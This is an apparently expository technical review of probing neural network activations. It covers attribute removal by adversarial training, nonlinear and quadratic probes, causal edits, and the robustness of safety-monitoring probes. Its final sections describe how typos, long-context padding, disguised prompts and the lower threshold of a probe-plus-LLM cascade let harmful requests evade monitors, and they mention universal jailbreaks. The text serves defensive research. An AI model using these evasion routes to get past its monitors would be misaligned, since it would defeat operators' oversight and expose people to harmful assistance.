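To find out which tweets still revealed the writer's race, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the adversarial training with ten random seeds and fitted a fresh probe to each encoder. They found 776 test tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. If the probes had erred independently at 56% accuracy, only about 270 of 10,000 tweets would have met that standard. Many of the 776 contained dialect spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Words in these tweets were rarer than words in tweets that split the probes evenly. Elazar and Goldberg attribute this to rare words getting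 few updates in training, which gives the encoder little opportunity to remove the information about race that they carry.

### When the attribute correlates with the task

In the balanced tweets, the task label carried no information about race. Kumar and colleagues study the more common case, where the task and the attribute are correlated, and find that the probe itself becomes unreliable.

The analysis starts from conditions that should favour the probe. The encoder is frozen, and its activation has two separate parts, one for the task and one for the attribute. A linear probe can classify every example correctly from the attribute part alone. Training picks the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Training with logistic loss eventually leads to the same boundary on separable data. The analysis also assumes a correlation between the task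 and the attribute: among the examples nearest the ideal boundary, the task features alone would separate the attribute's two values.

Under these assumptions, the probe provably gives weight to the task features even though they don't improve its accuracy. For example, suppose each activation has a gender feature and a profession feature. The examples with $z = 1$ are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those with $z = 0$ are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that reads only the gender feature has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two features scores +2 on every $z = 1$ example and −2 on every $z = 0$ example. Dividing by the length of its weight vector gives a margin of $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore selects the second probe, which depends on profession as much as on gender. If that probe succeeds on a new representation, its success could come entirely from profession.

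In their result on adversarial removal, a mixture of profession and gender left the adversary at 50% but gave the task a wider margin. This result rests on similar assumptions, namely that a linear layer follows the frozen encoder and that the task classifier and adversary are both linear. To prove that the mixture also scores better on the full adversarial objective, they further assume that the task and attribute labels agree on the examples nearest the task boundary, and that the attribute's features predict the task label there more strongly than they predict the attribute at the adversary's boundary.

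Real networks violate many of these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments with the language model RoBERTa. In one, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They varied the share of examples on which the task and attribute labels agreed. After adversarial training, probe accuracy rose with that share instead of falling to 50%. This alone doesn't prove that removal failed or that it succeeded, because a representation that contains only the task label still predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy when the labels agree on 80% of examples.

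They therefore measured whether the network used the attribute. Their spuriousness score looks at the examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the network}}{\text{accuracy of a network that ignores the attribute}} \right|$$

If the network gets 60% of these examples right and the reference network gets 80%, the score is 0.25. On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started from a network that ignored the attribute, adversarial training made the network start using it.

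They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion, since a network can contain a feature without using it. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) makes the same distinction. After image classifiers were trained with several methods to unlearn a misleading attribute, probes could still read it from the features almost as well as before, though the final classifier may no longer have depended on it. The objection matters when judging whether a hiring score is fair, but less so for privacy, where the information itself is the risk. A correlation between task and attribute also doesn't explain the leak in the tweets, because Elazar and Goldberg had balanced the two.

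### Age predictors and other recent cases

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a mouse's age from gene activity. They used an adversary to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the data series the sample came from. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times in each training step, then updated the encoder twice against it. The correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attributes fell during training.

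Even so, a fresh logistic regression probe fitted afterwards recovered considerable information about the attributes, compared with a baseline probe trained on shuffled labels. Stronger adversarial training mostly lowered the fresh probe's accuracy, but not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have lacked capacity, or that some attributes correlate with age, so removing them would reduce accuracy. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own test. Logistic regression is simpler than their adversary, which had several layers, so the adversary should also have been able to detect a signal that logistic regression can detect. They also kept the version of each network that predicted age best, and another version might have leaked less.

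Similar leaks appear in medical images and speech. In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), even after training with gradient reversal, three kinds of fresh probe could identify which of two image collections a skin-lesion picture came from, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. Eight scores not fitted to labels, most based on distances between activations, did no better than chance. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that gradient reversal lowered a linear probe's accuracy for gender and accent, but small neural networks could still recover some demographic information.

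### Choosing the data, the probe and the runs

The first choice is how to balance the probe's data. If race and sentiment are correlated in that data, the probe can predict race from sentiment alone. So when Elazar and Goldberg repeated their race experiment and trained the model on tweets with this correlation, they still fitted and tested the fresh probe on balanced tweets. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% when the model was trained without an adversary and 60.6% with one.

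A tester can also run the probe separately within each task class. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show why this matters, using Dutch census data. The task was to predict who has a high-level occupation, which was true of 20% of the women and 62% of the men in their sample. They hid sex with normalizing flows, a method that reshapes the distribution of activations, instead of gradient reversal. For sex, the table gives the AUROC of the best fresh probe:

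| Representation | Occupation AUROC | Sex AUROC, everyone together | Sex AUROC, within an occupation class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sex hidden across the whole dataset | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Sex hidden within each class | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the second row, a probe run on everyone together suggests that sex has been almost entirely removed, but within an occupation class it can be read as well as before. The chest X-rays edited with LEACE had the same problem. Logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks all scored about 0.51 on the pooled data, so a more powerful probe would probably not have helped.

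The third row has the opposite problem. Its 0.68 looks like a leak, even though occupation class alone predicts sex with an AUROC of (0.62 + 0.80)/2, or 0.71. So 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a pooled probe when the attribute and the task are correlated.

The tester also has to choose the probe's capacity. A linear probe alone would have missed part of the leak in the speaker study, so a tester should include nonlinear probes of several kinds. *FairNVT* (2026) repeats its check with neural networks of three and ten hidden layers. In *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues ran 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 using software that searches automatically for a good classifier. They concluded that most fair representation methods have serious problems removing sensitive information, even when the result looks fair at first.

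*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) repeats Hewitt and Liang's argument that very flexible probes can learn labels that the model does not represent in any useful way. This is a serious problem for explaining how a model works, but it matters less for checking whether an attribute was removed. If a probe predicts the attribute on new examples, the activation contains the information, whether or not it is useful to the model. Fitting the probe to shuffled labels, as in the mouse study, gives a baseline for how well the fitting procedure does with no information.

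A fresh probe has to be tested on people absent from its training data, not just on different rows of the dataset. If the same person appears in both the training and test data, the probe may identify that person and output the attribute it memorised for them. *TEMPER* (2026), which removes attributes from face-recognition data, therefore defines leakage as the strongest attacker's success on people absent from that attacker's training data.

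*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) studies methods that remove differences between hospitals' scanners from brain images. A frozen probe's results also changed with the random seed used to train it. Blurring the images lowered the probe's balanced accuracy to 0.07, the level of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Probes fitted to processed images identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.91.

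The result can also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, is probed. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to summarise hospital records, using gradient reversal to make the patient's recorded race unreadable from the activation of the prompt's last token. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and the five racial groups were balanced, so chance was 20%. At the checkpoint they had selected on validation data, a linear probe reached 20.3% and a small neural network 20.6%, both consistent with chance. After 800 more steps of the same training, the figures were 22.7% and 22.8%. The standard error with 2,500 test examples is 0.8 points, so recorded race had become readable again.

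This activation contained little information about race to remove, since the corresponding figures after ordinary training were 23.0% and 21.9%. The average activation over all the prompt's tokens contained more. At the selected checkpoint of the same model, a linear probe on that average still predicted race correctly about 32% of the time. Training directly against the average with a nonlinear adversary reduced this only to 30.8%.

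## Finding a feature that a linear probe misses

The fresh probes in the tweet and mouse studies found more than the adversary had. But a fresh probe can also miss a feature that the network depends on, as in the puzzle that BlueDot set in 2026. The model in the puzzle gets the feature right, so it must contain the information, and more than 100 entrants worked out where it was.

### Eight features and one failure

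The model's frozen sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network turns those into eight yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the text is a question or mentions a food, a person or a country. The model gets each feature right about 95% of the time or more. Entrants knew that one of the eight features was not represented linearly in the 64-entry activation after a particular layer.

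Igor Pereverzev fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to that layer for every feature. On seven features both probes had AUROCs of at least 0.995 and differed by no more than 0.001. For "country", the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. The seven successes make the failure informative, because a fault in the data or the fitting would probably have hurt other features too. Pereverzev then worked from simple explanations to complicated ones:

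| Test for "country" | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC 0.487 | An ordinary linear encoding at this layer |
| Small neural network | AUROC 0.987 | That the activation lacks the feature |
| Match with XOR, AND or OR of each pair of other labels | At most 0.512 in 63 comparisons | That "country" is one of these combinations of two other features |
| Nearest class centroid | Accuracy 0.495 | Class means far enough apart to be useful |
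| Length of the activation vector | AUROC 0.21, or 0.79 with the sign flipped | That length is the whole explanation |
| Quadratic probe on eight directions | AUROC 0.973 | That the feature needs a boundary more complex than a quadratic one |
| Squared projection on the "food" axis | AUROC 0.976 | That "country" needs a direction of its own |

The Boolean check tests whether "country" is a feature at all. If "country" had always equalled "food XOR person" (true when exactly one of the two is true), the network could have stored food and person and left later layers to combine them. The check compares only labels, so it doesn't show how the activation combines the features.

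Pereverzev concluded from the centroid test that the country texts have no single centre. The test can't show that. An activation $x$ is closer to the country mean $m_1$ than to the other mean $m_0$ when

$$2(m_1 - m_0) \cdot x > \lVert m_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert m_0 \rVert^2$$

The centroid test compares a weighted sum to a threshold, so it is another linear probe. If the country texts formed a tight ball and the other texts formed a shell around it, the two groups would have the same mean and the test would fail, as it did.

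Using vector length came closer, with an AUROC of 0.79, but that is still well short of 0.987. Country texts have shorter activation vectors on average, so the AUROC was below 0.5 until Pereverzev flipped the sign. Length counts every direction equally, so the remaining gap suggests that some directions matter more than others.

A quadratic probe can learn which ones:

$$s(x) = x^{\top} A x + w \cdot x + b$$

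The matrix $A$ holds a weight for every product of two entries. Pereverzev first reduced the activation to its eight principal components, the directions along which it varies most. This cut the number of weights to fit, not counting the constant, from 2,144 to 44. Two components gave an AUROC of 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

Such a matrix can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squared projections onto perpendicular axes. The two largest weights by magnitude were −8.47 and −2.58. A negative weight means that the score falls as the activation moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. The strongest axis alone had an AUROC of 0.944, and it was close to the direction that the linear probe for "food" had found, with a cosine of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same direction. So Pereverzev squared the projection onto the food direction and used it to predict "country", with an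 AUROC of 0.976.

That last number is the most convincing because the weights came from the food labels, so the rule could not have memorised which texts mention a country. The two features are also not correlated, since each of the four combinations of food and country had between 365 and 386 texts.

### One axis or a plane

A small example shows how one axis can hold two independent features. Let $F$ be +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if not, let $C$ do the same for a country, and put the text at

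$$p = F(2 - C) = 2F - FC$$

Texts that mention a country have $p$ = +1 or −1, and the others have $p$ = +3 or −3. The sign of $p$ gives the food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. Both country classes have a mean of zero, so a linear probe for "country" fitted with logistic loss can't tell them apart.

Another solver described "country" as hidden by an XOR with food. This is consistent with the Boolean check because the country label is independent of food, and only the activation combines the two. It stores them as the product $FC$, which depends only on whether exactly one of the two features is present. When the solver multiplied the position along an axis like this one by the sign of food, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%.

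A third solver, who won a prize, described "country" as distance from the centre of a plane. The solver trained a small network whose input was the activation projected onto a few learned directions. The network's accuracy was 94.7% with one direction and 97.3% with two, compared with 96.7% for a probe given all 64 entries. Country texts lay near the centre of the plane, and the other texts lay farther out. The angle around the centre predicted food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy, but it predicted country with 46% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

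The plane and the food axis are largely consistent descriptions, since a disc projected onto a line becomes a segment in the middle of it. They differ over whether the second dimension matters, and the evidence favours the plane. Adding the second dimension roughly halved the errors, from 5.3% to 2.7%. The solver also calculated the gradients of the network's own country output with respect to the activation, which requires no probe or labels, and found that two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of their variation. Pereverzev's results also support the plane, because they included a second, weaker quadratic axis and a main axis partly aligned with sentiment.

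Linear probes missed "country" at only one layer. They were 99% accurate at the layer before it and 96% accurate at the layer after. The prize-winning solver traced the loss to the layer's last operation, which sets negative numbers to zero. Before that operation, 53 of the 64 entries were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe using only those 53 was 98.1% accurate. Zeroing them deleted the linear copy of the feature and left the copy that depends on distance. An auditor who fitted linear probes at every layer would have found "country" without a nonlinear probe. Probing every layer is a sensible first step, though it would fail on a network trained to defeat linear probes throughout.

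On Pereverzev's own model, trained with gradient reversal against a linear adversary, a linear probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.519 and a nonlinear probe had one of 0.974. The country texts had split into two clumps with the other texts between them, although the training had not specified that shape. When Pereverzev added a loss to try to impose a shape, the clumps merged into one cloud. The linear AUROC rose to 0.650, and the nonlinear one stayed at 0.974. Pereverzev thinks the added loss also pushed the classes apart, which gave the linear probe a difference to detect.

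In a more unusual model by the prize-winning solver, which entries held "country" depended on three other features of the text. A linear probe was right 64% of the time, and a quadratic probe about 99%. The geometry differed from model to model, but the gap between the linear and quadratic probes persisted, so a tester should compare probes of different classes before looking for a particular shape.

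### What the solvers had and an auditor may lack

The solvers had labels for "country", a list of eight candidates, and the right layer, and BlueDot had told them that exactly one feature was not linear. They also had the model's outputs. Later layers receive only this activation, so if the model predicts "country" correctly, the activation must contain that information. If the neural network had also failed, the solvers would have known to try another probe.

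An auditor looking for evaluation awareness usually has no output that plays this role. If a linear probe and a nonlinear one both score at chance, the feature may be absent or both probes may have missed it.

It is hard to say how often linear and nonlinear probes both miss a feature that is present. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of a language model and a task. In ten of them, researchers could steer the model towards the task by adding a vector to its activations, but could not read the answer by passing the activations through the model's own output layer. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten. No decoder in the study recovered it in the other five, so without the steering results, the feature would have seemed absent in those cases.

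Not having a list of candidate features may be the worse problem. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one can test a feature that somebody has already thought of and labelled, but it can't suggest which features to test.

A more practical problem is that quadratic probes grow quickly with width. A full quadratic probe has 2,144 weights on 64 entries, but about 8.4 million on 4,096, a common width for a language model. Keeping only the principal components, as Pereverzev did, works if the feature lies among the directions that vary most. The prize-winning solver got only a shapeless blob from the same method because the other seven features contributed most of the variation.

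Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, recommend products of weighted sums instead, such as $(v_1 \cdot x)(v_2 \cdot x)$. One such product needs only two weights per entry of $x$, and the squared food projection is the special case in which $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal. They tested this by classifying whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on a product of the two words' features. The inputs were 60 scores, from applying 30 linear probes to each word. On one model, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.740, a full quadratic one 0.855 and a single product 0.930. The full quadratic classifier scored nearly perfectly on its training data, so it had probably overfitted.

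*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also gives an example closer to monitoring. A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so the error is an XOR of risk in the prompt and refusal in the response. Using the scores of two probes, one for risk and one for refusal, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.906, while the product of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.976. The paper proposes polynomial probes for safety monitoring partly because an operator can compute more of the polynomial's terms for difficult inputs, or when there is money for a stronger check.

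A quadratic probe also misses some features. Lee and Kondor built artificial features that need a polynomial of degree $N$. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, a probe of degree $N - 1$ performed at chance and a probe of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985. Raising the degree after each failure is reasonable, but failure at any degree doesn't rule out a feature that needs a higher one.

### When the probe learns the property itself

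More flexible probes bring the opposite risk, that a probe computes the property itself from other information in the activation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word had a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and the probe had to predict that tag. Representing these tags would not help a language model predict text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

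They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points at memorising meaningless labels. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't help. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

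The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The network probe tagged the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network probe was detecting "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combining them, which a probe is not supposed to do.

Selectivity has drawn two good objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that was 74.5% accurate on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although other experiments there suggested the opposite. If a word's identity is easy to read from the activation, even a modest probe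 can look up its random tag, so low selectivity may reflect the activation as much as the probe.

A control also has to suit the shortcut that a probe might take. Giving each text in the BlueDot data a random label would be useless, because the labels of new texts would be unpredictable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average, so they were using more than position.

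Whether it matters that a linear probe misses a feature depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier subtracted everything in their activations that was linearly related to a molecule's composition, then tried to predict its average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Linear probes found almost nothing, but boosted decision trees explained 68% to 95% of the variance. Steier considers the trees' scores misleading and recommends linear probes, which is right for measuring what is linearly accessible. But a tester who wanted to know whether all information about composition had been removed would take the trees' scores as evidence that some remained.

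In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise using the simplest probe that works, comparing it with probes on random representations, and carefully validating the result when a neural network succeeds where a linear probe fails. In the puzzle, the squared food projection provided that validation by replacing a flexible probe with an explicit rule.

### Editing the representation

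Even a simple rule that works on new texts shows only that the activation contains the feature, because information can pass through a layer without affecting the output. One entrant trained a network to put "country" into three chosen entries of the activation, and at one stage a fixed rule could read "country" from those entries with an AUROC of 0.9998. Yet replacing them with values typical of the opposite class moved the network's country score by only 0.02, because the network was getting "country" from the other 61 entries. After further training designed to make the network depend on those three entries, the same edit moved the score by 3.1.

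A causal check involves editing the representation and seeing whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The prize-winning solver moved activations towards or away from the centre of the plane and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving activations inwards for texts without a country changed the network's answer to "country" 82.1% of the time. Moving them outwards for country texts removed that answer 99.2% of the time. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases, so BlueDot's network uses distance from the centre almost exclusively to predict "country".

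In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, a researcher deletes the direction that a linear probe uses and measures the damage. For "country", the linear probe's direction is close to meaningless, so deleting it would probably do little and the feature would wrongly look unused. Deleting the food direction would also be misleading. It would set every projection to zero, the value that normally represents a text mentioning a country, and so add the feature to every text instead of erasing it.

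The BlueDot solvers could judge their edits by the network's country output. Where no such output exists, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use validation probes, which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit and on different data. They worked with the language model BERT and sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the masked verb must agree with "boy". Their edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject and were supposed to leave the number of "keys" unchanged.

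One validation probe measures completeness. If the edit should change singular to plural, completeness is the probability that this probe gives to plural after the edit. If the edit should remove number altogether, the probe should give 50% to each, and completeness falls as its probabilities move away from that. A second validation probe measures how little the edit disturbed the other noun. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to the gap between real and random tags, which has the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that changes nothing scores badly even though its selectivity is high.

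| Edit at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: linear, swaps the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: nonlinear, swaps the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: linear, removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: linear, removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference between 1.00 and 0.33 comes from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues suggest that an activation for a noun with no grammatical number doesn't correspond to any real sentence. The validation probes weren't trained on such activations, so their outputs may be unreliable. Swapping the feature's value instead of erasing it avoids much of this problem, as it would for "country".

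No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

Researchers also need to check their validation probes. Canby and colleagues first confirmed that theirs could detect both properties, with accuracies of 99.4% and 88.4% at the last layer, and trained them on data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. Using separate training data would not have been enough by itself. Two linear probes fitted to different halves of the BlueDot texts would both have missed "country", so their agreement would not have been evidence that the feature was absent.

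## Testing a probe against hostile inputs

The edits in the last section changed a network's activations directly, but someone using a deployed model can usually change only its text or image input. A probe that works on ordinary inputs may fail on inputs chosen to evade it. Adversarial training of the probe means refitting it on such inputs without changing the network.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as one optimisation inside another. The inner one searches for the altered input with the highest loss, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower that loss. For a linear probe on a frozen network $h$, the objective is:

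$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} L\big(w \cdot h(x') + b,\; z\big)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the correct label for input $x$, and $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the tester allows. If $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains only $x$, this is ordinary training. The choice of $\mathcal{B}$ matters because adversarial training mainly protects against the types of attack used in training.

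### How far a small shift can move the score

The inner search is usually hard, because it has to work through the whole network. It becomes easy if the attacker can shift the activation itself by any vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. A linear probe's score then changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$$

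The change is largest when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold. If $\lVert w \rVert = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the score can move by at most 1, so an attacker can flip the probe's classification of an example with a margin of 0.8 but not one with a margin of 1.3. Multiplying the weights by ten doesn't make the probe safer, because the margins and the largest possible change in score both grow tenfold.

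The bound also solves the inner search. The worst shift lowers every margin $m$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so with the threshold at a probability of 50%, the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert)}\right)$$

If an attack lowers a margin of 0.8 by 1.0, the logistic loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing at even odds. For a margin of 1.3, the same attack raises the loss from 0.24 to 0.55. Robust training therefore favours weights that give large margins relative to their length.

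None of this settles what altered inputs can do. The bound limits the change in the activation, but a tiny change to the input can change the activation a lot. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because there may be no text that shifts the activation in the worst direction. A person who wants harmful help can also rewrite the whole request, as long as the model still gives a useful answer.

### What ordinary typos do to a probe

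In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far typing errors move activations in three small language models. A single typo rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. Rotating an activation of length $R$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it by $2R\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0.73$R$ to 0.94$R$ for these angles. If a linear probe's boundary passes through zero, an activation of length $R$ is at most $R$ from it. Comparing the shift with the distance to the boundary therefore guarantees that the probe's answer stays the same only for activations that point almost straight along the probe's weights.

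In practice the damage was smaller, partly because the effect of a typo fades. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained. David and colleagues then tested a linear probe that reads the last token of a user's message and flags malicious requests. They added common typing errors, an average of 3.3 changed characters per message, many of them near the end. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

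| Probe on one token | Clean text | Text with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on clean text | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Fitted on text with random typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Fitted and read after a short fixed text that follows the message | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The first probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.01, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed most of the problem. Refitting the probe on altered text recovered about 70% of the loss without making it worse on clean text. Moving the probe a few tokens away from the typos worked even better. A small neural network that read the same token as the first probe lost 12.5 points, so extra flexibility didn't help.

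Probes that combined all the tokens in the message lost at most half a point. But one of these probes, which averages a neural network's output over all tokens, lost 16.8 points when every second word had a typo. Resistance to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. Changing the source of the data did more damage than the typos. The accuracy of five types of probe fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81% on datasets left out of training, with no typos added.

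### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how such shifts affect probes designed to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and used separate short prompts to set the alarm thresholds. The test data also included long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and attacks that another language model had disguised. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

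They also varied the harmless data. The ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all the short test prompts did. A threshold that happened to suit the validation data would therefore gain no advantage from this in the test.

To choose thresholds and compare classifiers, they combined the error rates $e_i$ on the different datasets into one weighted error:

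$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight because nearly all traffic is harmless.

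The individual error rates are more useful to a tester than the combined figure. They are also safer to rely on, because applying the formula to the selected probe's nine published rates gives about 4.2%, while the published total is 2.64%. The first four columns below give the share of attacks missed, and the last gives the share of harmless long prompts flagged:

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming | False alarms, long prompts |
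|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly all long-context attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and each attack token scores +10 while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but when trained on short prompts it still missed most long-context attacks.

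The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average. In the example, a window inside the attack scores +10 however much code surrounds it. But a long text has many windows, and any of them can raise a false alarm. The probe in the fourth row has a severe form of this problem. It scores a text by its most suspicious individual tokens and misses very few attacks of any kind, but it flags 44% of harmless long prompts. A tester who looked only at the attack columns would pick it as the most robust.

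An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of long-context attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. A better probe design solved most of the problem at a much lower cost.

The selected probe was only slightly better than the plain linear probe against automated red teaming, with an advantage of about 22 prompts out of 431. To check that disguising a request had not made it harmless, Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the reply a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

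Even so, 42.46% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, and these prompts were only weakly adaptive. In early experiments, giving the attacking model feedback over ten rounds worked no better than ten independent first attempts, so the researchers dropped the feedback. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

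The miss rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing so many attacks. With a weight of 1, the selected design missed 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts and had a false alarm rate of 0.21% on ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, those rates were 42.46% and 0.7%.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

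Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of the disguised attacks as the selected probe, but running it on every prompt is expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is at or below $t_0$, flags it if the score is at or above $t_1$, and sends it to Gemini if the score is in between.

At its best setting, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. It consulted Flash on fewer than 10% of prompts (the paper gives both 8% and about 3%). Consulting Flash more often raised the error because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

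Against hostile inputs, a cascade has a weak point at the lower threshold. For an attack with probe score $s$,

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \Pr(s \le t_0) + \Pr(t_0 < s < t_1 \text{ and the language model misses it})$$

Suppose a disguise puts 30% of attacks below $t_0$ and 50% in the middle band, where the language model misses one in five. The cascade then misses 30% + 10% = 40% of attacks. A perfect language model would reduce this only to 30%, because attacks that score below $t_0$ never reach it.

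A second classifier is still valuable if it makes different mistakes. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested this with inputs optimised to lower the score of one activation probe. The probe's true positive rate fell from 100% to 47.5% at a false positive rate of 5%, while that of a separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%. After the attack, the text classifier was the better of the two. In a cascade, though, it could help only with inputs that the probe passed on to it.

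This is a reason to set the first threshold low, as Anthropic does. In a two-stage system without probes, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from their own red teaming, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Outside the official bounty programme, experts still found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most of the target questions) for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

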